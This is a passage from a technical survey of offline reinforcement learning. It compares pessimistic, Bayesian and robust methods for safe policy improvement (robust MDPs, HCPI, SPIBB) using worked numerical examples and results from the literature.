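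Their experiments support the claim about coverage. In four simple video games, with 500,000 recorded steps each, a greedy method did well on data from a random player and badly on data from a near-optimal player. A pessimistic method, which penalised departures from the recorded behaviour, could match the near-optimal player and improve somewhat on more exploratory ones. The exception was Freeway, where, with moderately random data, the greedy method came close to optimal play but the pessimistic method barely improved on imitation. Each result averages only three runs, so the experiments provide little evidence about rare failures.

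### Comparing with the baseline

The worst-case regret in these theorems is a loss against the best option, whereas safe policy improvement measures a loss against the baseline. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, analyse both. Their baseline picks each option as often as it appears in the data. For a single decision, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the worst-case loss against it is of the order of 1/√n_min for an optimistic rule. For a pessimistic rule it is at most of the order of

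(√n₁ + √n₂ + … + √n_k) / n,

where n is the total number of trials. In the example, with 400 trials of A and four of each of the others, the two figures are 0.5 and 0.125. Spreading the same 480 trials evenly over the 21 options would make both 0.21. This is because every option would then have the same error bar, and adding or subtracting the same amount everywhere does not change the choice.

Measured against the baseline, pessimism has a clear advantage when the data are uneven, as they usually are when a single policy produced them. The advantage shrinks if the learner can keep adjusting after deployment. Sentenac and colleagues find that optimism has the better guarantee on both measures over a period much longer than the original record, because there is time to benefit from exploration.

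### Averaging over plausible models

A Bayesian learner can drop the penalty and pick the option with the highest posterior mean. If the problems come from the learner's prior, no rule has a higher average reward, because this one maximises the expected reward for every dataset.

Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, use this setting to argue against subtracting error bars. In their example, one option is known to be worth exactly 0, and each of the others has a posterior mean equal to β times its posterior standard deviation. A rule that subtracts β standard deviations scores every option 0, so it may choose the certain 0. If β is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.25, that choice gives up an expected reward of 0.75. In their simulations, choosing the highest posterior mean had clearly lower regret than a published pessimistic rule.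 That rule was extremely cautious, subtracting about 24 standard deviations in the 50-dimensional tests, but they also found no milder penalty that beat the posterior mean. They say subtracting an error bar is still right for someone who wants to maximise a low percentile of the reward.

*Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2024) likewise concludes that the choice between greedy and pessimistic rules depends on how performance is measured, and that the greedy rule suits an average over problems drawn from the prior. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) tests this on simulated problems and finds that the greedy policy performs better on average.

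These results support Basic RL less strongly than they may seem to, because a posterior mean already contains caution. Suppose the learner's prior for each of the twenty options has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Four noisy trials then move the estimate only 14% of the way from 0.40 to the sample mean. An option needs a sample mean above 1.125 to beat A, nearly the same as the 1.18 it would need under the pessimistic rule. With a prior centred on 0.60, the learner would usually switch. The Bayesian rule can therefore do well in both cases, but only if the prior is right.

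*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to problems with many steps. Its method, NEUBAY, trains 100 neural-network models of the environment on the same data and learns a policy that does well on average across them. The policy bases its actions on what has happened since deployment, so it can try an unfamiliar action and drop it if the result is poor. In a small test with one familiar option worth 0.5 and one that never appears in the data, NEUBAY's approach lost a little when the unknown option was worse and gained a lot when it was better. A strongly penalised learner always chose the familiar option.

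On 33 benchmark datasets of simulated robot control, NEUBAY set the best mean score so far on seven, three of them by a statistically significant margin. Its averages were still below those of the best cautious method in each of the four groups of tasks, narrowly in one (80.1 against 83.6) and by a wide margin in another (28.8 against 64.9). Results depended on coverage:

| Type of dataset | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
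|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

Restoring a small penalty made almost no difference to the average on the main group of 12 datasets, and a very large one cut it from 80.1 to 57.4. On one dataset from a simulated hopping robot, however, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. NEUBAY is also somewhat cautious itself, since it cuts off a simulated trajectory when its models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the data.

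NEUBAY's higher averages sometimes came with wide variation between training runs. On one walking task, it scored 106.4 against 95.5 for the previous best method, but its standard deviation over six runs was 23.0, compared with 0.4 for the earlier method. Ni and colleagues also tuned their settings in the true environment, which is common on these benchmarks but impossible for an organisation with only a fixed dataset. They suggest restoring penalties where safety is critical. A hospital, for example, often wants to avoid trying unfamiliar actions after deployment.

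Caution can also come from limiting how far the new policy may move from the old one. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, study this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons between answers. The objective is the expected reward minus 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities differ from those of a reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can raise or lower the reference probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^η. With η = 1, an answer that the reference policy gives 1% of the time can rise to at most 2.7%, however high its estimated reward.

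A lucky estimate therefore cannot dominate the policy. This protection weakens quickly as η grows, and at η = 5 the factor is 148. Wu and colleagues prove that greedy choice needs good data about only one policy in this setting, and in their simulations it performed about as well as more elaborate methods. Their guarantee applies to the reward after the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so it does not rule out a large missed gain in the reward itself.

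## Guarding against every plausible environment

In a one-step problem, a pessimistic rule can lower the estimate of each option separately. With many steps, an error in one action's estimate can affect the estimates of others, so a cautious method has to evaluate whole policies. The robust approach scores each policy by its lowest return across an uncertainty set of environments. Its guarantee covers every environment in the set, but it can reject a policy that beats the baseline in all of them.

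### How large the set is

The uncertainty set, as before, lets each transition distribution T differ from its estimate by at most e(s, a) in total. Petrik and colleagues write this as

Σ |T(s′ | s, a) − T̂(s′ | s, a)| ≤ e(s, a),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. This sum is the L1 distance between the two distributions, so T lies in a ball of radius e(s, a) around the estimate. The distance is 0 if the two are identical and 2 if they have no next state in common.

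The radius e(s, a) comes from a standard inequality. After N observations, the estimate is further than e from the truth with probability at most 2^|S| exp(−Ne²/2), where |S| is the number of states. Dividing the permitted failure probability δ equally among all state-action pairs, and solving for e, gives

e(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) × log( |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) ),

where |A| is the number of actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every ball then contains the true distribution.

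These balls can be very large. In the sepsis problem, with 750 states, 25 actions and δ = 0.05, the radius is about √(1065/N). If physicians gave a dose to 200 patients and 150 improved, the estimated probability of improvement is unlikely to be off by more than 0.06, but the radius is 2.3. Since no two distributions are more than 2 apart, the ball contains every possible distribution, including one under which all patients die. Shrinking the radius to 0.12, which would allow an error of 0.06 in that probability, would require about 74,000 patients. Most of the excess comes from the term 2^|S|, which appears because the inequality has to hold for every possible grouping of the next states.

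### The max-min policy

A *robust MDP* has an uncertainty set Ξ in place of a single transition function. The usual objective is the policy with the highest worst-case return:

π_R = argmax over π of [ min over M in Ξ of ρ(π, M) ]

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, connects this problem to a two-player game. The learner picks a policy, and an opponent picks the environment that makes its return as low as possible. A modified Bellman equation gives the solution:

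V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ min over T of Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

With an L1 ball, the inner minimum is easy to find. The opponent moves e/2 of the probability from the best next states to the worst state in the model. Suppose a dose leads to a state worth 40 with estimated probability 0.75 and to a state worth 20 with probability 0.25, for an average of 35. With e = 0.2, the opponent moves 0.1 of the probability from the better state to death, worth −100, even if no patient in the records died after this dose. The average drops to 21. The opponent does the same at every later step.

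This calculation works one pair at a time only if the opponent's choice for one pair does not restrict the choice for another. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that sets that split up in this way, by state or by state-action pair, are usually called *rectangular*. Grand-Clément explains that rectangular sets allow efficient algorithms, adapted from those for ordinary MDPs. But they also lead to more caution, because the opponent may make all the estimates wrong in the worst direction at once, which is far less likely than any one of them being wrong. Grand-Clément also covers sets that limit this, including one called "lightning does not strike twice", which caps the number of states where the transitions may depart from the estimates.

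### The acceptance test

The max-min policy can still be worse than the baseline, so the standard robust method adds a test. It adopts π_R only if

min over M of ρ(π_R, M) > max over M of ρ(π_b, M),

and otherwise it returns the baseline. This is safe whenever the set contains the true environment. The new policy's real return is at least the left-hand side, and the baseline's is at most the right-hand side.

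The two sides of the comparison can refer to different environments, however, which makes the test very hard to pass. Suppose the physicians' policy has a return between 22 and 38 across the set of plausible environments. A new policy then needs a worst-case return above 38. Even the physicians' own policy would fail as a candidate, because its worst-case return is 22.

Petrik and colleagues use a two-state example to show a possible drawback of guarding against every plausible environment. In the first state, whose transitions are known, the baseline takes an action worth 0 and the optimal policy takes one worth 1. Both policies then take the same action in the second state, where the outcome is uncertain and adds either 10 or −10 after discounting.

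| | Favourable environment | Unfavourable environment |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the optimal policy | 11 | −9 |
| Return of the baseline | 10 | −10 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

The optimal policy's return is 1 higher than the baseline's in both environments. The test rejects it because its lowest return, −9, is below the baseline's highest, +10. To pass, a policy would have to gain more than 20 in the first state. This threshold grows with the size of the rewards in the second state, so the test can reject arbitrarily large improvements.

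In this example, the search for a max-min policy found the right answer, and only the test rejected it. In other problems, the search itself chooses the wrong policy. If the first state also had an exit with a guaranteed return of 0, the max-min policy would take it, because 0 is better than −9. But in the favourable environment, the exit returns 10 less than the baseline.

### Maximising the guaranteed gain

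Petrik and colleagues therefore compare the two policies within the same environment. They look for the largest gain g for which some policy satisfies

ρ(π, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) + g for every M in Ξ.

For any one policy, the largest such g is its smallest difference from the baseline over the set. The problem is then to find

π_S = argmax over π of min over M in Ξ of [ ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M) ].

The baseline scores 0, so the best score is never negative. If the set contains the true environment, π_S is at least as good as the baseline there, so it meets the SPI requirement with ζ = 0 without a separate test. In the two-state example, the optimal policy scores 1 and the exit scores −10.

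The acceptance test uses a cruder version of the same score, the policy's lowest return minus the baseline's highest. This is never higher than the policy's smallest difference from the baseline, but it can be much lower. In the example, the smallest difference is 1 and the cruder score is −19.

The new criterion also comes with a limit on the loss against the truly optimal policy π*. The loss is no larger than the baseline's own loss, and no larger than

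2γR_max / (1 − γ)² × [ ē(π*) + ē(π_b) ],

where ē(π) averages the radius e over the states that policy π visits in the true environment, using the actions it takes there. The bound for Basic RL has the same factor in front, but it contains the largest error over all pairs. Here, a badly estimated pair does no harm if neither the optimal policy nor the baseline ever uses it. This resembles the one-step result that a pessimistic learner mainly needs good data about the best option. Petrik and colleagues prove exactly the same bound for the standard robust method with its acceptance test, though, so it says nothing about the difference that the two-state example reveals.

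This method, called robust baseline regret minimisation, measures regret against the baseline. Other work on robust MDPs, such as *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), measures regret against the best policy in each environment, as the one-step theorems do. The two measures can disagree. Suppose the baseline always earns 0.5, and an alternative earns 1.5 in one environment and 0 in another. At worst, the baseline falls short of the best policy by 1 and the alternative by 0.5, so the alternative has lower regret by the second measure. But it earns 0.5 less than the baseline in the second environment, which SPI with ζ = 0 forbids.

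### Why the best policy may be random

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state, but maximising the guaranteed gain can require a policy that chooses at random. In another example from Petrik and colleagues, the first choice is between a safe action worth 2 and a risky one. In environment 1, the risky action leads to a second choice, between 2 and 3. In environment 2, it ends with a return of 1. The baseline takes the risky action, then takes 2 if it reaches the second choice. Any sensible replacement takes 3 there, so only the first choice remains to be decided.

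| First choice | Gain over the baseline in environment 1 | Gain over the baseline in environment 2 | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Safe action | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Each with probability 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

No deterministic policy guarantees any gain, but tossing a coin guarantees a gain of 1/2. The ratio between these guarantees is unbounded, so searching only deterministic policies can miss all of the gain that could be guaranteed.

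The practical loss is smaller than this suggests. If the two environments are equally likely, all three policies in the table have an average gain of 1/2, and randomizing only makes the gain equal in both environments. The two deterministic policies are never worse than the baseline and sometimes better, yet they score 0 under the criterion, the same as the baseline. A hospital may well prefer one of them because, as Grand-Clément notes, it is hard to explain to practitioners why part of the decision should depend on a random number generator.

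### Why the problem is hard to solve

Petrik and colleagues prove that maximising the guaranteed gain is NP-hard, even for rectangular sets. Finding the environment in which one given policy compares worst with the baseline is already NP-hard. The environment that minimises a single policy's return can be found state by state, because making any state's future worse can only lower that return. Comparing with the baseline is harder because the aim is a low return for the policy and a high one for the baseline, and each change to the transitions may affect both. The proof builds environments in which the choices of transitions represent the true or false values of variables in a logical formula. The difference in returns reaches its minimum only if those values make the formula true, so any fast method for finding the minimum could also solve satisfiability, a standard hard problem, quickly.

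The problem is easy when the transitions under the baseline's actions are known exactly. The baseline's return is then the same in every environment of the set, and subtracting this constant does not change which policy is best. The problem therefore reduces to the ordinary max-min problem, which is solvable in polynomial time.

The approximate algorithm treats every problem as if it were this easy case:

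1. For each state, set the radius e to zero for the action that the baseline takes, and leave it unchanged for all other actions.
2. Find the max-min policy for this smaller uncertainty set.

The algorithm keeps the estimated values of the baseline's actions and marks down all others for uncertainty. The new policy therefore departs from the baseline only in states where the estimated gain outweighs the markdown. In the two-state example, both policies take the baseline's action in the uncertain second state, so the algorithm ignores the uncertainty there and picks the optimal policy.

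Petrik and colleagues defend the assumption on two grounds. The baseline usually produced the data, so its actions have the most observations. Errors in the estimated transitions also tend to affect both policies alike and cancel out when the policies are compared. Neither point always holds. For example, the data may contain only two visits to a state that the baseline seldom reaches, both successful by luck. The algorithm then treats success there as certain, and the new policy may choose actions that lead to that state. If the assumption is false, the safety guarantee does not apply.

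### A website and a battery

Petrik and colleagues tested the approximate algorithm on two simulated problems. The first models customers using a website as a grid of 36 states. The grid's 12 columns are stages of the interaction, each with a reward between −3 and 5, and its three rows describe the customer, for example by level of satisfaction. Four actions can move the customer along either dimension, but a move along the columns may fail, with a probability that depends on the row. The baseline would be optimal if the rows made no difference. The researchers collected up to about 3,000 transitions with a policy that acted at random and averaged the improvement over 40 runs.

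With few samples, the approximate algorithm clearly had the best average return, while Basic RL could be much worse than the baseline. Petrik and colleagues conclude that their algorithm reliably finds safe policies, but an average over 40 runs is weak evidence for that because it gives little information about rare failures.

The design also weakens one argument for the assumption, because a random policy produced the data and so the baseline's actions had no more observations than the others. Spread evenly, 3,000 samples give each of the 144 state-action pairs about 21 observations and, at δ = 0.05, a radius of about 1.8. The algorithm treated the baseline's actions as known and the others as almost completely unknown, even though it had the same amount of data on both. Its good results with few samples may come as much from this built-in preference for the baseline as from a sound measure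 of uncertainty.

The second problem is energy arbitrage, which means buying electricity when it is cheap, storing it in a battery and selling it later. The physics of the battery is known, so only the movements between ten price levels have to be estimated. This takes ten distributions for a problem with 1,000 state-action pairs. The baseline comes from a simplified model with three price levels. Low prices are common in the data and high prices are rare, so the uncertainty differs greatly between states. Over five runs for each sample size, the approximate algorithm did best in most cases, and a max-min policy computed without the baseline did about as well as Basic RL.

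The gains in this problem look very small. The plotted improvements lie between −0.20 and 0.15 on an axis that Petrik and colleagues label in percent, though it may show fractions. The approximation also fits this problem badly. Prices move the same way whatever the battery's owner does, but the algorithm, read literally, treats those movements as known only if the owner follows the baseline, so every departure from the baseline looks riskier than it is.

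### Objections from Laroche and colleagues

Laroche and colleagues left the approximate algorithm out of their benchmarks for three reasons. First, they call its central assumption very restrictive. If the baseline gives every action some probability, as it did in all their experiments, then every action is a baseline action, every radius is zero, and the algorithm becomes Basic RL. Petrik and colleagues had assumed a deterministic baseline, so this limits the method's scope but is not an error. Second, the algorithm is too slow for the many thousands of runs needed to measure rare failures. Third, keeping the guarantee without the assumption requires a conservative safety test, which consistently failed in their experiments.

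On a grid of 25 states, the standard robust method returned the baseline for every dataset of fewer than 50,000 episodes, and changing the confidence level made little difference. This happened because, in all the experiments, at least one state-action pair had so few observations that its error radius was 2, the maximum.

When they switched the test off, the max-min policy often stayed in the middle of the grid and never went to the goal, the only place with a reward. The records covered the middle well and showed that staying there would certainly return zero. Some states near the goal were rarely visited, and because the uncertainty set covers rewards as well as transitions, the worst-case return there could be below zero. The max-min criterion therefore ranked a certain zero above a probable success. Laroche and colleagues say that this criterion favours over-conservative policies, but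 here the policy also performed worse than the baseline in the real environment.

Later methods also compare both policies in the same environment. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this *relative pessimism* and contrasts it with *absolute pessimism*, which maximises the worst-case return. The method's setting β controls how closely the imagined worst case must fit the data. Under the paper's assumptions, relative pessimism with any β ≥ 0 yields a policy no worse than the one that collected the data, while absolute pessimism does so only for some values of β. Relative pessimism has this guarantee because the baseline's score against itself is always 0, a fact that Petrik and colleagues also relied on. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the guarantee, over a known range of settings, to any reference policy,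 whether or not it collected the data.

### High-Confidence Policy Improvement

The uncertainty set is so large because it has to cover every transition in the environment. High-Confidence Policy Improvement (HCPI), the method of Thomas and colleagues, has no model of the environment at all. It estimates the new policy's return directly from the recorded episodes by *importance sampling*, which multiplies the return of each episode by the weight

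w = Π π(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t),

where the product runs over the steps t of the episode. Episodes that the new policy would produce more often than the baseline count for more. Suppose the baseline gives a high or a low dose with equal probability, and the new policy gives the high dose 90% of the time. An episode with three high doses has a weight of 1.8³, or 5.8, and one with three low doses has a weight of 0.2³, or 0.008. The average weighted return is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected return, as long as the baseline sometimes takes every action that the new policy may take.

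This estimate does not depend on the Markov assumption, so crude patient states do not bias it. It does require the baseline's action probabilities. A website can log these, but hospital records do not contain them, so analysts have to estimate them.

Thomas and colleagues turn the weighted returns into a lower confidence bound in three ways and test each on simulated data from a skewed distribution, with 100,000 trials and a permitted error rate of 5%.

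| Lower bound | Extra assumption | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration inequality | None | 0% |
| Student's t-test | The average is normally distributed | Below 5% at first, rising towards it with more data |
| Statistical bootstrap | Resampling the data shows how much the average varies | About 5% |

The concentration inequality gives a true guarantee but is very cautious. The other two need less data, but they can fail more often than δ allows if their assumption is wrong. (The statistical bootstrap has nothing to do with baseline bootstrapping.)

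The full method has three steps:

1. Use a fifth of the episodes to find one candidate, namely the policy with the highest estimated return among those likely to pass the test.
2. Compute the candidate's lower bound from the remaining four fifths.
3. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the required minimum, and otherwise report "No Solution Found".

The split avoids testing many policies on the same data, which would make it more likely that one passes wrongly. If the same data were used to test two policies, each with a 5% chance of passing wrongly, the chance of at least one error could be as high as 10%, and it would be far higher in a search through thousands of policies.

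In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set the minimum to the baseline's estimated performance. This avoids one weakness of the robust acceptance test, which uses the baseline's best return in any plausible environment. The baseline's recorded episodes measure its return directly. With 19,275 patients, the standard error for the physicians' policy is only about 0.3 on a return of 30.

Petrik and colleagues object that such methods adopt or reject a policy as a whole. A candidate may clearly improve on the baseline in 740 well-documented states but be risky in the other ten. If that risk lowers the bound below the minimum, the method rejects the whole policy, including the improvements. HCPI can reduce this problem by mixing the new policy with the baseline, but it uses the same mixing proportion in every state.

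On Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill, the version with the concentration inequality never changed the policy when it had only 50 episodes of data. It found an improvement with 900 episodes, or with 400 when cross-validation chose the mixing proportion. With 5,000, all three versions reached an optimal policy. Thomas and colleagues also ran HCPI repeatedly, collecting new data with each accepted policy. On Mountain Car, fewer than 0.6% of the policies it declared safe were unsafe, well below the permitted 5%. They saw no errors on a small grid or on an advertising problem built from a large company's data, but the advertising result rests on only ten trials.

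The guarantee for each round does not carry over to a long series of rounds. "High Confidence Policy Improvement" originally put the chance of at least one bad policy in k rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05, the bound for ten rounds is 50%.

Laroche and colleagues had to relax the method much further to make it useful on small datasets. They used the t-test version and tried ten values of δ. The best compromise between mean performance and safety was δ = 0.9, or 10% confidence.

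### The cost of long episodes

Importance weights multiply at every step, so their spread can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Suppose the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new policy always takes the first. After H steps, 1/2^H of the episodes match the new policy and have a weight of 2^H, and the rest have a weight of zero. For 13 steps, the average stay in the sepsis records, only one episode in 8,192 has a nonzero weight.

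In *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) prove that the mean squared error of importance sampling can grow in proportion to 2^H. A common variant, which divides by the sum of the weights, can need a number of episodes proportional to 2^H to reduce its error by a constant factor.

These are worst cases, and the growth depends on how far the new policy departs from the baseline. In the two-action example, the average squared weight measures the loss of precision:

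| Probability of the first action under the new policy | Average squared weight after 13 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the baseline) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 620 | About 3 × 10²¹ |
| 1 | 8,192 | About 10³⁰ |

Over many steps, HCPI can test a small change to the policy but not a large one, even if the baseline tried both actions thousands of times in every state. It treats each episode as a unit, so it cannot combine the first half of one episode with the second half of another, as an estimated model does.

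Guo and colleagues reduce the problem by building policies from *options*. An option is a smaller policy that runs for several steps until a stopping condition ends it, and its actions can depend on the states along the way. If both policies choose among the same options, only the choice of option affects the weight. If each option also lasts at least J steps, the worst-case growth falls from 2^H to 2^(H/J). For 30 steps and three-step options, it falls from about a billion to about a thousand. In their simulated taxi problem, options cut the error by about a factor of ten, but the approach requires a baseline that already chooses among such options.

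## Keeping the baseline where data are scarce

The robust acceptance test and HCPI both accept or reject a new policy as a whole. Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB), a 2019 method by Laroche and colleagues, treats each state-action pair separately. It optimises as Basic RL does where the data contain enough examples of a pair, and copies the baseline where they do not. Engelen and colleagues describe it as one of the most commonly used SPI methods.

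### The mean as goal, the worst case as constraint

SPIBB starts from the following problem, in which M̂ is the estimated model and Ξ the uncertainty set:

maximise ρ(π, M̂) over all policies π,

subject to ρ(π, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − ζ for every M in Ξ.

A max-min method maximizes the worst-case return, so it can select a policy that is certain to return zero over one that would probably succeed. Here the worst case only determines which policies are allowed. The best allowed policy is the one with the highest return in the estimated model, which is used as a proxy for the average return over all plausible environments.

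The constraint compares the two policies in the same environment, as Petrik and colleagues proposed, so checking it is NP-hard even for a single policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) therefore describes SPIBB as an approximate solution to an intractable problem.

If every state-action pair had enough observations, the estimated model would be accurate everywhere, and Basic RL's policy would be close to optimal and therefore safe. Datasets hardly ever satisfy this condition. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) note in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* that the smallest state-action count is almost always zero, even in very small problems. SPIBB extends the result to datasets where some pairs have too few observations.

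### Copying the baseline's probabilities

A state-action pair is uncertain if it has fewer than N∧ observations, where N∧ is a threshold that the user chooses. The uncertain pairs form the set

B = { (s, a) : N(s, a) < N∧ }.

The main version of the method, Πb-SPIBB, allows only policies that satisfy

π(a | s) = π_b(a | s) for every (s, a) in B.

Π_b stands for the set of all such policies. The algorithm looks for the member of Π_b with the highest return in the estimated model, using a modified form of policy iteration:

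1. Build the estimated model from the data and list the uncertain pairs.
2. Start with the baseline as the current policy.
3. Compute the value Q(s, a) of every action in the estimated model under the current policy.
4. In each state, give every uncertain action its baseline probability, and give all the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest Q.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

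Step 4 is the *projection step*. Ordinary policy iteration would put all probability on the action with the highest Q, even if that action was not well observed. The projection takes time proportional to the number of actions, so SPIBB runs about as fast as Basic RL. Laroche and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to the best policy in Π_b for the estimated model. The algorithm never constructs the uncertainty set. Galesloot and colleagues point out that the set serves only to formulate the guarantee.

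Πb-SPIBB can change the policy in a state only if at least two actions there are well observed. If every action is uncertain, the policy stays the same as the baseline. It also stays the same if only one action is well observed, because that action can receive only the probability the baseline already gives it. When the baseline produced the data, it must therefore have varied its choices in that state for the method to change anything. If physicians always gave the same dose to patients in a certain state, the method cannot change the treatment of those patients.

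### One state worked through

Suppose a state has four actions and N∧ is 10. (If the baseline produced the data, the counts would normally follow its probabilities more closely. These numbers keep the arithmetic simple.)

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline probability | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Observations | 50 | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| Estimated value | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
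| Basic RL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Πb-SPIBB | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Π≤b-SPIBB | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

Basic RL puts all the probability on action 4 because of two good results. Πb-SPIBB treats actions 3 and 4 as uncertain and keeps their baseline probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. It gives the remaining 0.7 to action 2, which has a higher estimated value than action 1.

Π≤b-SPIBB is a variant that may lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it:

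π(a | s) ≤ π_b(a | s) for every (s, a) in B.

Its projection step goes through the actions from highest to lowest estimated value. It gives each uncertain action its baseline probability until it reaches a well-observed action, which receives all the remaining probability. In the example, action 4 receives 0.1 and action 2 receives the other 0.9, so nothing remains for actions 1 and 3.

The state's true value under each policy depends on how accurate the estimates for the two uncertain actions are. The next table assumes the estimates for actions 1 and 2 are correct.

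| | All estimates correct | Action 4 really worth 0 | Action 4 really worth 0 and action 3 really worth 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.16 | 0.86 | 1.36 |
| Πb-SPIBB | 1.24 | 0.94 | 1.44 |
| Π≤b-SPIBB | 1.38 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Basic RL | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |

Πb-SPIBB beats the baseline by 0.08 in every column because it moves a probability of 0.4 from an action worth 1.0 to one worth 1.2 (0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08). Both policies take actions 3 and 4 equally often, so the values of those actions don't affect the difference, however wrong the estimates are.

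This protection means that Πb-SPIBB misses a gain of 1.76 if action 4 really is worth 3.0 (first column). Suppose action 4 is worth either 3.0 or 0 and the other estimates are correct. Basic RL then has the higher average performance if the chance of 3.0 is above about 35%, and Πb-SPIBB does if the chance is lower. Whether SPIBB raises average performance therefore depends on how often extreme estimates from very few observations turn out to be right.

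Copying the baseline also limits how far errors spread to earlier decisions. If action 4 is really worth 0, Basic RL overestimates the value of this state by 3.0, and its policy may choose earlier actions that lead to it. Πb-SPIBB overestimates the state by only 0.3, because it gives the false estimate a weight of 0.1.

### Why the variant has no guarantee

Π≤b-SPIBB does better than Πb-SPIBB in the first two columns, but in the third it falls 0.28 below the baseline. If q is the true value of action 3, the variant's gain over the baseline is

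0.4 × (1.2 − 1.0) + 0.2 × (1.2 − q).

The gain turns into a loss when q is above 1.6. Four observations with an average of 0.5 may not be enough to rule that out, so the variant can remove a good action because of a few unlucky results. Laroche and colleagues prove that Π≤b-SPIBB converges but have no safety theorem for it, and Scholl and colleagues classify it as a heuristic.

There are still good reasons to expect the variant to work well. The damage from wrongly dropping an action is limited by the probability that the baseline gave it, whereas Basic RL can move all the probability to an action that did well in the data only by chance. A competent baseline also tends to avoid bad actions, so actions that are rare in the data are more likely to be bad. Laroche and colleagues use this tendency to explain why the variant lost its advantage when they collected the data with a random policy.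 They also suggest that it may be less suitable for repeated rounds of learning, where trying uncertain actions again can provide useful data.

### What the threshold does

N∧ sets how far the method may depart from the baseline. In the four-action example, raising it takes Πb-SPIBB from Basic RL to the baseline in three steps:

| N∧ | Uncertain actions | Policy | Value if action 4 is worth 0 | Value if action 3 is also worth 3.0 |
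|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | None | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 4 | 0, 0.9, 0, 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 5 to 30 | 3 and 4 | 0, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.94 | 1.44 |
| 31 or more | At least 2, 3 and 4 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.86 | 1.36 |

With N∧ = 0, no pair is uncertain, so the method is the same as Basic RL and needs another rule for actions that never occur in the data. Laroche and colleagues gave such actions the lowest possible value in their Basic RL runs, because giving them the highest possible value produced very poor policies. In the versions that Scholl and colleagues and Galesloot and colleagues describe, a pair with exactly N∧ observations also counts as uncertain, so the method copies the baseline for actions that never occur even when N∧ = 0.

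With an infinite N∧, every pair is uncertain and the resulting policy is the baseline. The best threshold is somewhere in between and depends on facts that can't be determined from the data. In the table, a threshold of 3 or 4 is best if action 3 is as poor as it looks, and a threshold between 5 and 30 is best if its true value is 3.0.

If N∧ stays fixed while the dataset grows, more pairs pass the threshold. Eventually every action the baseline sometimes takes is well observed, and the policy approaches the best one that uses only those actions. A user who wants a stronger guarantee can instead raise N∧ as data accumulate.

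Once a pair passes the threshold, SPIBB uses its estimate without any allowance for error. Suppose single observations of actions 1 and 2 have a standard deviation of 1. Their estimated values differ by 0.2, with a standard error of 0.23. Without other information, the chance that action 1 is better is about 19%, but SPIBB still moves all of action 1's probability to action 2.

### The safety theorem

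Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy π_new that Πb-SPIBB returns performs no more than ζ below the baseline in the real environment, where

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (2 / N∧) × log( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) ) − [ ρ(π_new, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) ].

The first part of the formula is an error term, which limits how far the estimated model can mislead the comparison between the two policies. Its factors have the following origins:

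- V_max is the largest absolute value that a return can have. Doubling all the rewards doubles the possible loss.
- 1 / (1 − γ) reflects how many steps matter. It is 20 for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99.
- √(2 / N∧) is the usual decline of statistical error with more observations. Quadrupling N∧ halves the error term.
- |S| |A| is the number of state-action pairs, which share the permitted failure probability δ.
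- 2^|S| comes from the same inequality as the radius of the uncertainty set. Its logarithm is proportional to the number of states. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, point out that the exponent |S| is a generous upper limit on the number of states that can actually follow an action.
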